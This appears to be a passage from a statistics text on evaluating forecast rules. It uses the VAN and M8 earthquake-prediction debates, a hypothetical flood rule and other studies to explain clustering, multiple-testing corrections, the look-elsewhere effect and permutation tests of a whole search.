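Three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began reporting in 1981 that electric signals in the ground preceded Greek earthquakes. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. Critics and supporters argued for years about whether it had more successes than chance would produce, and according to Luen and Stark they even disagreed about how many successes there were.

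Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, examined 29 predictions from 1987 to 1989. The published rules left open how far away, how soon and how large the predicted earthquake could be, so Mulargia and Gasperini tested every combination. The lowest p-value was 0.17. They also ran the test backwards and found that large earthquakes tended to come shortly before the predictions, with p-values as low as 0.03. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because only two of the 80 combinations they tried for the backward test gave p-values below 0.05.

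Another problem is that their formula adds up the lengths of all the alarms, counting overlapping time more than once. This exaggerates what guessing would achieve, which is unfair to VAN. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, calculated that 29 alarms of 22 days add up to 60% of the period but covered only 42% of it. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "The VAN earthquake predictions"*, also noted that two other researchers had found a technical flaw in Mulargia and Gasperini's procedure.

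Kagan avoided the overlap problem by shuffling the earthquake dates a million times. Under the VAN group's most recently proposed rules, 7 of 36 earthquakes counted as predicted. The shuffled catalogues averaged 3.3 successes, and 3.6% of them had at least 7. With an American catalogue in place of the Greek one, there were 6 successes and the p-value rose to about 0.1. Kagan warned that the group had adjusted its rules after seeing the results, which in principle should invalidate any p-value.

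Four of the 7 successes were earthquakes that struck within 20 km of one another between 18 May and 6 June 1988, and only two predictions covered them, so the successes were also not independent of one another. The usual remedy is to remove aftershocks and foreshocks before testing, but there is no agreed way to identify them. Kagan used a formula that deletes any earthquake too close to another in time and space. One setting left 6 successes out of 30 earthquakes, with a p-value of 3.3%, and another with longer time windows left 3 out of 27, with a p-value of 35%. The Berkeley thesis uses better tests to show that the earthquakes left after removing aftershocks still do not occur independently, so removing aftershocks does not solve the problem in general.

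Kagan then tested the simple rival rule, which raised an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the Greek catalogue. Like VAN, it had 7 successes, compared with 2.2 expected from shuffled dates, but it put less space and time under alarm and needed no electrical equipment. Kagan chose its two settings "after brief experimentation", so the rule had some benefit of hindsight, though VAN had at least six adjustable settings. Kagan concluded that a real link between the signals and the earthquakes was still possible, but that it would have to be weak.

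### The M8 forecasts of great earthquakes

M8 is an algorithm from Moscow that counts recent earthquakes within circles of 668 km radius. When activity in a circle becomes unusual in several ways, M8 raises a five-year alarm there. *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (1997) describes a first retrospective test covering 1985 to mid-1991. M8 would have predicted 8 of 10 strong earthquakes, and randomly assigned alarms matched this result in 2.87% of trials.

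The forward test was more convincing. Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues (1999) reported in *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* that five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck the test area around the Pacific from 1992 to 1997. M8 predicted all five with alarms covering 36% of the space and time. A companion algorithm, MSc, reduced the alarms to 18% and still predicted four of the five. If each earthquake has an independent chance of falling within an alarm, the probabilities of doing as well by luck are 0.006 and 0.004. For magnitude 7.5 and above, M8 predicted 10 of 19 earthquakes with alarms covering 40%, and guessing would do as well about one time in five. Kossobokov and colleagues suggested that the weaker result might reflect a doubling in the worldwide rate of the largest earthquakes in 1993–1996. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their p-values, which assume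 a steady rate.

Luen and Stark object that the calculation ignores clustering in time and holds the predictions fixed. M8's alarms depend on recent earthquakes, so M8 could in principle gain from clustering as their naive rule does. Marzocchi, Sandri and Boschi concluded in *On the validation of earthquake-forecasting models* that M8's abilities were very likely overestimated, arguing in part that the developers' alarm fractions were too low. Molchan and Romashkova checked this against the actual alarms for 1985–2009. The alarm fraction was 36.2% with the developers' method of estimating earthquake rates and 36.3% with the method Marzocchi and colleagues preferred.

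The longer record has weakened the case for M8 more than either objection. From 1992 to 2009, M8 caught 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 up to 8.5. Molchan and Romashkova give a p-value of 3.7% for this result, or up to 6.4% after allowing for uncertainty in the local rates. One more earthquake would have changed the 6.4% to 3.8% if M8 had caught it, or to 9.4% if M8 had missed it. M8 caught all four earthquakes in their table up to 1997. There were originally five, but a later revision lowered one to magnitude 7.9. After 1997, M8 caught 6 of 14. With about a third of the space and time under alarm, guessing would do at least as well roughly 30% of the time.

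Clustering among the great earthquakes does not explain M8's hits. The 18 earthquakes include two close pairs, one near New Guinea on 16 and 17 November 2000 and one in the Kuril Islands two months apart in 2006–07. M8 missed all four. If each pair counts as one event, the record becomes 10 of 16 and the p-value falls to about 1.3%. The remaining question is whether M8 does better than an equally large set of alarms from a simple rule, such as declaring an alarm around every recent great earthquake.

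Kossobokov, one of M8's developers, partially compared M8 with a different simple rule, which waits three-quarters of the usual interval after each large earthquake and then keeps the alarm on until the next one. The share of time under alarm plus the share of events missed is about 0.70 for that rule, by Kossobokov's figure, and 0.52 for M8 in 1992–2003. The 0.70 is a general figure, not a score on the same earthquakes.

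Kossobokov has used the clustering argument against rival forecasters. Kagan and Jackson published daily earthquake probabilities for the western Pacific, and Kossobokov turned these into alarms and tested them on 218 earthquakes from April 2002 to September 2004. The alarms clearly beat guessing, but they did no better than guessing when he removed the 67 aftershocks. *Prediction of extreme events*, from the same Moscow institute, also notes that many extreme events cluster, contrary to the usual simple model of random occurrence.

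### How many independent trials there are

Overlapping alarms and clustered events both make a record look longer than it is, and a study of electricity prices shows how large the difference can be. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether official market notices, read by a language model, helped to forecast sudden price rises in Australia. They issued a forecast every 15 minutes in five regions for 64 days, or 30,720 in all. One of their questions was whether a spike would begin within the next 24 hours.

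A single spike makes the correct answer "yes" for all 96 forecasts issued in the day before it. The answer was "yes" for about 480 of the 30,720 forecasts (1.56%), and these came from only five spikes, which began on three days. A test that treated the forecasts as independent would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues instead cut the period into 22 blocks of three days and drew whole blocks at random, with repeats, to see how much the result varied. Only two blocks contained any "yes" answers. The notices improved the forecast score by 0.37%, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 9.74% to a gain of 1.39%, so the test was inconclusive.

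### Moving whole stretches of time

Drawing or shuffling whole blocks keeps the order of events inside each block, so a run of floods stays a run. Researchers also use this method, called the block bootstrap, to test a whole search at once. In a simpler method, the time shift, the analyst slides the whole series of alarms along the record, leaves the events where they are, and counts the hits at each position. This keeps the runs of alarms and floods intact and changes only the alignment between them.

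In the clustered flood record, we can shift the flood rule's ten alarms together to 40 positions, with any that run past the end wrapping around to the start. They catch 2 floods on average, the same as when alarm years are drawn at random. But the count varies about twice as much, because a run of alarms tends to catch several floods or none. The alarms catch no floods at 17 positions and 6 or more at 4 positions, including the true one, so the p-value is 4/40, or 0.10. They catch all 8 floods when shifted one year earlier than their true position, so the rule's alarms match the previous year's floods better than the same year's.

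| What the analyst moves | Possible arrangements | Share with 6 or more hits |
|---|---|---|
| Single years | 847,660,528 | 0.0012 |
| Five-year blocks | 40,320 | 0.005 |
| Ten-year blocks | 24 | 0.042 |
| The whole series of alarms | 40 | 0.10 |

The p-value rises from top to bottom as the rearrangements break up fewer of the runs. Five-year blocks are too short here because a boundary splits the last wet spell. Longer blocks leave few possible arrangements, and with 24 arrangements the p-value can't fall below 0.042. The record has only three wet spells, and no method of shuffling can turn them into 40 independent trials. A longer record would help.

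Time shifts can also expose a poor model of chance. Kossobokov applied the western Pacific probability maps for 2002–2004 to the 231 earthquakes of the same months ten years earlier. The maps beat guessing by even more than they had on the earthquakes of 2002–2004. This advantage could not be predictive skill, because the earlier earthquakes had already happened. Kossobokov attributed it to clustering, though the maps may also have drawn on those same earthquakes, because Kagan and Jackson calculated them from the accumulated catalogue.

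Lin and colleagues ran a placebo test on earlier data by giving the forecasting model market notices shifted by seven days. The model's hourly spike forecasts were no better with the correct notices than with the shifted ones. Lin and colleagues did not run this test on the 24-hour forecasts, where the notices had seemed to help.

Alarms for seasonal events need to be shifted by whole years. Otherwise a summer alarm can end up in winter, and the real forecast looks skilful only because its alarms fall in the right season. Trends are harder to handle. If both heavy autumn rain and floods became more common over the 40 years, the true alignment would beat most shifted ones even if one autumn's rain had no bearing on the next year's floods. The analyst then has to remove the trend first or compare the forecast with a rule that includes it.

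## How a search produces lucky rules, and corrections for its size

The flood rule's p-value of 0.0012 applies to a single rule fixed in advance. Because the analyst kept the best of 200 rules, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of 200 worthless rules does at least as well. To isolate the effect of the search, suppose that the town's floods do not cluster, so that drawing years from a hat is a fair model of chance.

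### The chance of at least one lucky rule

One worthless rule falls short of 6 hits with probability 1 − 0.0012. If two rules are independent, both fall short with probability (1 − 0.0012)², and M independent rules all fall short with probability (1 − 0.0012)^M. In every other case there is at least one lucky rule. For any p-value p, therefore,

chance of at least one lucky rule = 1 − (1 − p)^M

DelSole's *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (2010) traces this reasoning to Gilbert Walker, a meteorologist who searched weather records for signs of the coming Indian monsoon and published the calculation in 1914. For the flood rule, the formula gives 22% with 200 rules and 71% with 1,000. The table shows how the best score grows with the size of the search when every rule is worthless and raises 10 alarms.

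| Rules tried | Average hits of the best rule | Chance that the best has 5 or more | 6 or more | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 14% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 52% | 6.0% | 0.24% |
| 200 | 5.2 | 95% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | nearly 100% | 71% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 38% |

As the number of tries grows, the best score rises quickly at first and then slowly. A guesser's best score in 200 tries averages 5.2 hits, so the flood rule's 6 hits are only 0.8 above that average. If the rules raise different numbers of alarms, the analyst must compare p-values instead of hits. The formula then slightly overstates the risk of a lucky result, because hits come in whole numbers and many rules cannot have a p-value of exactly 0.0012.

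The same thing happens with correlations. DelSole generated 200 series of random numbers and compared each with 57 years of Indian monsoon rainfall. The best one had a correlation of 0.38. A single random series would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about once in 280 tries, but the best of 200 would about half the time.

DelSole and Tippett, in *Pitfalls of Statistical Inference*, set their students a similar problem. A forecaster compares 30 years of hurricane counts with 50 variables from around the globe and picks the one with the highest correlation, 0.6. To test a correlation r over n years, statisticians convert it to

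t = r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

which is 3.97 here. A single worthless predictor gets that far from zero with probability 0.00046. The best of 50 independent ones does so with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00046)^50, or 2.3%, so the finding survives a 5% test.

If the forecaster had also tried 12 time windows for each variable, such as its average in each of the 12 preceding months, the search would have covered 600 predictors. The chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.6 by luck would then rise to 24%. To pass at the 5% level, one predictor chosen beforehand needs a correlation of 0.36, the best of 50 needs 0.57, and the best of 600 needs 0.66.

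### What belongs in the count

The analyst remembers trying 200 rules, which combined ten predictors, five thresholds and four time windows, but the true count may be much larger. If the analyst also tried three definitions of a flood, say 4.8, 5 and 5.2 metres at the gauge, there were 600 tries, and the chance that at least one rule would match the flood rule by luck is 52%. Tide data that the analyst examined for a week and then dropped also count. If the computer tested every pair of the 200 rules, raising an alarm only when both agreed, that added 19,900 tries.

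DelSole and Tippett give an example with only three tries. An investigator correlates an invented index called DOOM with winter temperature over 50 years and finds 0.2 for December, 0.1 for November and 0.3 for October. The October correlation exceeds 0.28, the usual 5% threshold for 50 years, so the investigator publishes it. But the chance that at least one of three independent tries gives a correlation as large as October's by chance is about 10%, and October would have needed about 0.34 to be significant at 5%. A reader who sees only the October figure cannot make this correction without knowing about the other two tries.

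A rule also gets extra chances to pass by luck if the analyst tests it again after each new year of data and stops when it passes. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, call this the "look-elsewhen" effect. They find it small in particle physics, where the threshold is very strict and physicists analyse data in a few large batches, but it matters more at looser thresholds.

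The effective number of tests can exceed one even when a researcher runs only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish fishing, in which someone runs many tests and reports the best, from cases where a researcher looks at the data, makes a sensible choice about how to analyse them, and runs one test, but would have made a different sensible choice if the data had been different. Suppose the flood analyst had plotted the ten predictors against the floods instead of using a computer search, noticed that wet autumns stood out, and tested only autumn rainfall. If snow depth had stood out, the analyst would have tested that instead. The single p-value of 0.0012 does not account for the tests that other data would have prompted.

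One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a study linking men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The predicted pattern was not significant among American students when the researchers used the same questions as in Denmark. It became significant after they dropped two questions they had found unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have been reasonable, but it depended on the data, and the published p-value doesn't account for that.

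Researchers often reply that they ran only one analysis and that it is unfair to judge them by what they might have done. Gelman and Loken answer that a p-value already depends on what might have happened, since it includes the probability of results that did not occur. Anyone who reports a p-value therefore has to say which test they would have run on other data. The only complete defence is to fix the analysis choices before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends doing so and reporting every configuration tried, including the unfavourable ones.

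It is also unclear how many other people's searches belong in the count. Grosso and colleagues describe a graduate student who counts the places searched in one analysis, while the head of the experiment might count every analysis by hundreds of colleagues, so a result that looks striking to the student can look ordinary to the head. In 1968, when physicists were looking for new particles as bumps in graphs, the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the whole field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Among that many, chance alone would produce several bumps of four standard deviations every year, but one of five standard deviations only about once in 35 years. This is partly why particle physicists still require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Grosso and colleagues recommend that researchers correct for the search in their own analysis and state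 exactly what they counted.

### Overlapping rules and the look-elsewhere effect

The formula treats every rule as an independent try, but many of the analyst's 200 rules are nearly the same. Lowering the rainfall threshold from 400 millimetres to 380 might add one alarm and leave the other ten unchanged, so if the 400-millimetre rule is lucky, the 380-millimetre rule almost certainly is too. Two hundred exact copies of one rule would amount to a single try. Because the analyst's rules overlap, they amount to fewer than 200 independent tries, and the formula overstates the chance that at least one is lucky.

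A common way to estimate the effective number starts from the correlations between the tests. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) mentions one such formula, published by Nyholt in 2004. When M tests all have the same correlation r with one another, it reduces to

effective number = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − r²)

Suppose the 20 rules built on each predictor have correlations of 0.9 with one another and the ten predictors are unrelated. Each group of 20 then counts as 4.6 independent tries, and the whole search as 46. With 46 tries, the chance of a lucky rule as good as the flood rule falls from 22% to 5.5%. The conclusion about the flood rule therefore depends heavily on how correlated the rules are, and formulas that convert correlations into a number of tries are only approximate. Repeating the search on data without a signal measures the effect of the correlations directly.

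The overlap can be strong in weather maps. A global map of air pressure has thousands of grid points, but pressure at neighbouring points rises and falls together. DelSole estimated that April's average sea-level pressure across the tropics and middle latitudes is equivalent to about 28 independent series. East–west winds near the surface vary over shorter distances and are equivalent to 208. Seven such fields together are equivalent to about 500, still far more than the number of years in any modern record.

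Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the chance of a bump at least as high as the observed one at that place, and the global p-value is the chance of such a bump anywhere in the range searched. The global value divided by the local one is the trial factor. When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson in 2012, its local p-value was 1.7 in a billion. Its global p-value, for masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a unit of particle mass), was 1.7 in ten million, so the trial factor was about 100. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) puts the factor for the Higgs searches at only 20–30. The factor depends on the range of masses searched, so a figure without the range means little. The same paper gives about 300 for a search for gamma-ray signals from clusters of galaxies and about 1,000 for claims about patterns in the early universe.

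Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived an approximate formula for a search along a continuous range:

trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

where N is the number of effectively independent regions in the range and Z is the height of the bump in standard deviations. In one of their examples N was 5.58, so a bump of five standard deviations has a trial factor of about 36. This is much more than 5.58 because the search also slides to the best position inside each region. The flood analyst would face the same penalty after trying every possible rainfall threshold instead of five. All the thresholds between 300 and 500 millimetres may amount to only a few independent regions, but picking the very best one gives luck more room than that small number suggests.

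### A search through 41,741 climate predictors

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, ran a large search and then tested it. Climate models disagree about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Researchers had reported several features of today's climate that go with high or low sensitivity across the models, so measuring such a feature in the real world might show which models to believe. To search for these features automatically, Caldwell and colleagues took 48 variables, such as temperature and cloud, from 28 models and calculated averages, year-to-year variation and seasonal swings for many latitude bands, seasons and heights. They compared the resulting 41,741 candidate predictors with the models' sensitivities. The 28 models correspond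 to the 40 years in the flood record.

They counted the predictors whose correlation with sensitivity was above 0.7 or below -0.7. Then they replaced the 28 sensitivities with random numbers, counted again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real count was higher than 95% of the random counts, which suggested that some of the predictors were real.

However, that test treated the 28 models as independent, but research groups share ideas and computer code. Caldwell and colleagues removed the most closely related models one by one. The real count hardly changed until they had removed at least four, so the 28 models contain only about 24 independent ones. The test assigned a separate random value to every model, even the near-copies, so the random comparison had more independent cases than the real data and produced too few strong correlations.

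By the standard formula for correlations, 41,741 worthless predictors tested on 28 independent models would produce an average of 1.4 correlations above 0.7. With 24 models, the average would be 5.9. Losing four models therefore increases the number of lucky predictors about as much as making the search four times as large.

Caldwell and colleagues then combined the related models into a smaller set of independent ones and repeated the test for every plausible number of independent models. The count of strong correlations was always below the level that random numbers reached 5% of the time. They concluded that chance could explain all 41,741 relationships, but they did not rule out a real predictor. A weak one would be hidden among thousands of chance correlations of the same size. They also noted that the humidity predictors another team had found in an earlier generation of models did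 not hold in the newer one.

### Four corrections on one list

Suppose that, instead of searching, the analyst had written down six rules before looking at the floods. Here are their results over the 40 years, sorted by p-value, with the threshold each p-value must meet under four common corrections that all aim for a 5% error rate.

| Rule | Alarms | Hits | p-value | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
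|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 10 | 6 | 0.00124 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.00833 | 0.00833 |
| Snow depth | 13 | 6 | 0.00845 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.01000 | 0.01667 |
| Sea temperature | 6 | 4 | 0.00952 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.01250 | 0.02500 |
| Soil moisture | 11 | 5 | 0.0245 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.01667 | 0.03333 |
| River level | 10 | 4 | 0.0894 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.02500 | 0.04167 |
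| Air pressure | 10 | 3 | 0.312 | 0.00833 | 0.00851 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Rules accepted | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without correction, the first four rules pass at 5%. If all six were worthless and independent, at least one would pass by luck up to 26% of the time. The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting at least one worthless rule. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm each keep it at or below 5%, under different conditions.

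The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of rules. Each of the six rules therefore needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.00833, and only the rainfall rule has one. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the six rules passes by luck is at most 6 × 0.00833 = 0.05. This limit holds however much the rules overlap. But when they overlap heavily, this chance falls well below 5%, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be. Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, propose a less strict version for tests that are all correlated in the same way.

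Šidák's correction sets the lucky-rule formula, 1 − (1 − c)^6, equal to 0.05 and solves for the threshold c, which is 0.00851. The snow rule's p-value of 0.00845 is below this threshold but above Bonferroni's, so the rule passes only under Šidák's correction. The gain over Bonferroni is always small, and the method is guaranteed to work only if the rules are independent. Hemerik warns that it can accept too many worthless rules when p-values are negatively correlated, meaning that when one rule is lucky, another tends to be unlucky.

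Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success. The rainfall rule meets the first threshold, 0.05 ÷ 6. Five rules remain, so the next threshold is 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, which the snow rule meets. The sea-temperature rule then meets 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. The soil-moisture rule does not meet 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.01667, so the method stops, and neither that rule nor the ones after it pass.

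Although Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each acceptance, the chance that it accepts any worthless rule is still at most 5%. Suppose that N of the six rules are worthless. Before the method accepts its first worthless rule, it can have accepted at most the 6 − N good ones, so the threshold is still no looser than 0.05 ÷ N. The chance that any of the N worthless rules has a p-value of 0.05 ÷ N or less is at most 5%, however much the rules overlap. Holm's method accepts every rule that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, but its threshold for the best rule is the same, so it helps only an analyst who wants to accept several rules.

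The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless rules among those accepted. The threshold for the rule in place k on a list of M is 0.05 × k ÷ M. The analyst starts from the bottom of the list and goes up until a p-value meets its threshold, then accepts that rule and every rule above it. The air-pressure and river-level rules fail. The soil-moisture rule passes because its p-value of 0.0245 is below its threshold of 0.0333, so the procedure accepts it and the three rules above it.

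If an analyst checks p-values from largest to smallest and stops at the first one that meets its threshold, every rule with a smaller p-value also passes, even if it missed its own threshold. Hemerik gives the p-values 0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185 with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. An analyst who starts from the smallest stops at 0.024, which misses its threshold, and accepts one rule. Starting from the largest, the analyst stops at 0.030, which meets its threshold, and accepts three.

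The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for most positively correlated ones. For other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it holds if the analyst divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. For six rules the divisor is 2.45, and the soil-moisture rule no longer passes.

The choice of correction depends on how the accepted rules will be used. A town that will base its flood warnings on one rule suffers if that rule is worthless, so it needs a family-wise guarantee, and Holm's method is a better default than plain Bonferroni. An analyst who wants a shortlist to test on later floods can tolerate a few worthless rules, and Benjamini–Hochberg will miss fewer good ones.

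### The flood rule after 200 tries

With 200 rules, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. The flood rule's p-value of 0.0012 is about five times that, so it fails. Šidák's threshold is almost the same, and Holm's first step uses the Bonferroni threshold. A rule with 10 alarms and 7 hits has a p-value of 0.000047 and would pass.

Benjamini–Hochberg might accept the flood rule, depending on the other rules. The threshold for the fifth-best rule is 0.00125, just above the flood rule's p-value. If four other rules also scored 6 hits with 10 alarms, the procedure would accept all five. Accepting them is reasonable if the five are near-copies that the analyst had planned to test anyway. If the whole search consisted of such groups, it would contain only 40 different rules, and the flood rule would pass a Bonferroni correction for 40 rules.

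But the analyst must not change the list after seeing the scores. Suppose a single rule scored best, and the analyst then adds five variants of it, with thresholds of 399 millimetres, 398 and so on, that raise exactly the same alarms. The list grows to 205 and all six rules now pass, although the record contains no new evidence.

Schutte, Olivetti and colleagues, in *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant*, found the same weakness on weather maps. They tested where winters turn colder after a sudden warming high in the atmosphere. When they applied Benjamini–Hochberg to every grid point north of 20°N, with an allowed false discovery rate of 10%, a point needed a p-value below about 0.009. When they applied it to northern Europe alone, where most points had low p-values, the threshold was about ten times as high, which is looser than an uncorrected 5% test. They advise researchers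 to choose the region before looking at the results. In a random sample of 50 articles cited by the UN climate panel's chapter on extreme weather, 18 marked significant points on a map, and 17 of those made no correction.

### Ten indicators of the Bank of England's interest rate

Chen (2026), in *Revisiting the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*, compares uncorrected and corrected results. Historians disagree about what guided the Bank of England when it set Bank Rate, its minimum lending rate, under the gold standard. Chen used monthly figures from 1870 to 1913 to test whether changes in ten indicators, such as gold flows, exports and the Bank's reserves, helped to forecast changes in Bank Rate. Chen repeated the test in 37 seven-year windows, each starting one year after the last, and counted how often each indicator passed.

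| Indicator | Passes uncorrected | With false-discovery control | With Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's reserves | 13 of 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Government bond prices | 11 of 37 | 4 | 3 |
| Industrial share prices | 7 of 37 | 3 | 2 |
| Exports | 8 of 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-month market rate | 5 of 37 | 0 | 0 |

Before correction, the Bank's reserves passed in more windows than any other indicator, but they passed in none after the Bonferroni correction. An analyst who looked only at the uncorrected results would have named them the best predictor.

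Even the corrected columns don't account for the full search. In each window, Chen tried delays of one, two and three months for every indicator and kept the smallest of the three p-values. A worthless indicator therefore has about a 14% chance of passing without correction, so it would pass in about 5 of the 37 windows. The three-month rate passed in exactly 5. The corrections allow for the ten indicators but ignore the three delays and the 37 windows. By luck alone, about five results across the whole table would pass the Bonferroni correction, and Chen's ten indicators had eight. Neighbouring windows also share six of their seven years, so one lucky stretch can produce several passes in a row.

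Chen treats the windows as exploration and relies on a test over the full period, which covers all the delays of an indicator together. The p-values were below 0.001 for gold flows, 0.0016 for share prices, 0.0059 for exports, 0.30 for bond prices and 0.33 for reserves. Chen applies the ordinary 5% level to these results. With a Bonferroni correction for ten indicators, the threshold is 0.005, so gold flows and share prices pass and exports just miss. Exports pass under Holm's correction, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625. These results are much stronger than the counts from the windows, but they come from the same 44 years that Chen had already explored.

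### When nobody knows the size of the search

All four corrections need a value for M, and often no one can supply it. Mulargia, a critic of the VAN earthquake predictions, has studied this problem in earthquake research. Mulargia (1997), in *Retrospective correlation*, showed that tuning a method on past data can make an insignificant correlation look highly significant, and calculated the bias for one case. Mulargia (2001), in *Retrospective selection bias (or the benefit of hindsight)*, doubted that researchers could usually identify every choice and allow for it. The alternatives are to test the rule on separate data or to dismiss every finding without an extremely small p-value, such as one corresponding to six standard deviations or more.

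A result six standard deviations above chance has a p-value of about one in a billion, so it would still be significant after correcting for a search through 50 million independent rules. No rule can reach that level on the flood record, because even a perfect one, with 8 alarms and 8 hits, has a p-value of 13 in a billion.

It is often enough to turn the calculation round and ask how large a search the finding could survive. Solving the lucky-rule formula for a 5% chance gives

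largest M ≈ 0.051 ÷ p

The flood rule would still pass the correction after a search through up to about 41 independent rules. The limit is about 112 for the hurricane predictor with a correlation of 0.6, about 1,080 for a rule with 7 hits, and about 13,500 for the crash roulette's published probability. A reader who does not know the true M can still judge whether it was probably above or below the limit. The flood analyst admits to trying 200 rules, so the flood rule fails unless those 200 overlap enough to count as 41 or fewer independent rules.

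An error in M also has a fairly small effect, since going from 200 rules to 1,000 raises the average best score by only 0.6 of a hit. But the calculation cannot help when the search was open-ended. If the analyst would have followed up any pattern that stood out, for example, no one can say whether the search amounted to 50 tries or 50,000.

### What a strict correction costs

Many researchers object that strict corrections discard real discoveries, and simulations support this objection. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated 20,000 trials of an app. Each trial measured 20 outcomes, and the app truly improved three of them.

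Without correction, each of the three real improvements had an 81% chance of being detected, so a researcher would find about 2.4 of them on average. With Bonferroni or Holm, the researcher would find about 1.3, and with Benjamini–Hochberg about 1.5. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that when the app did nothing, uncorrected testing produced at least one false success in 64% of trials, compared with about 5% under each of the three corrections. The choice between corrections may matter less than researchers expect. In the simulations in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Holm was no better than Bonferroni at finding at least one real effect.

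The correction misses real rules more often when events are rare. Suppose one of the analyst's 200 rules is real and catches each flood with probability 75%, using 10 alarms in 40 years. It needs 7 hits to pass Bonferroni, and it will get that many on 8 floods only 37% of the time, so the correction would discard this valuable rule more often than not. If the analyst lowered the threshold to 5 hits, which is enough for a single rule at the 5% level, the real rule would pass 89% of the time. But about three worthless rules would also pass on average, and the analyst could not tell from the record which rule was real.

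A looser threshold therefore only exchanges one kind of error for another, because eight floods are too few to pick one rule out of 200. The analyst can reduce both errors by testing fewer rules. DelSole suggests limiting predictors in advance to about a tenth of the number of independent cases, or four for a 40-year record. Four predictors with five thresholds and two time windows make 40 rules. If the analyst had chosen those 40 before looking at the floods, the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.00125, and the flood rule would have passed with the same 6 hits.

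## Repeating the whole search on data without a signal

Formulas for the number of independent tries in a search can disagree. Under the correlations assumed earlier for the 200 flood rules, Nyholt's formula gave 46. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) uses another formula for trading strategies, which divides the square of the number of rules by the sum of all their squared correlations. This formula gives 12 for the same flood rules. Using 12 instead of 46 lowers the chance that at least one worthless rule matches the flood rule from 5.5% to 1.5%.

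Such formulas can be very inaccurate. In one of Nikolopoulos's simulations, the formula treated 500 worthless strategies, whose scores had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, as 1.6 independent ones. If that were right, the best score would have averaged about 1.0 standard deviations from zero. It averaged 2.07, about the same as for the best of 15 independent strategies.

Rerunning the search makes these formulas unnecessary. The analyst destroys any link between the predictors and the floods, runs the entire search again and records the best score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how well the best rule scores when no rule has any real skill. Caldwell and colleagues tested climate predictors in much the same way.

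### Shuffling the floods and searching again

For the flood rule, the procedure has six steps.

1. Write the search down as a program that a computer can repeat. It has to include every predictor, threshold and time window that the analyst tried, and the way the analyst picked the winner.
2. Run it on the real record. Score each rule by its hypergeometric p-value and keep the smallest, which is 0.0012 here.
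3. Deal out the 8 floods to the 40 years at random, and leave the predictors as they are. If floods cluster, move them in blocks instead.
4. Run the whole search on this shuffled record and keep the smallest p-value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 9,999 shuffled records.
6. Count the shuffled records whose best score is at least as good as the real one. Add one, for the real record itself, and divide by 10,000.

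Suppose 899 shuffled records do at least as well. The p-value is 900/10,000, or 0.09, so the flood rule fails a 5% test. By the lucky-rule formula, this p-value means the 200 rules were equivalent to about 76 independent tries. The standard error of the p-value is about 0.003 with 10,000 records, but it would be about 0.03 with 100, which is too large to tell whether the true p-value is below 0.05.

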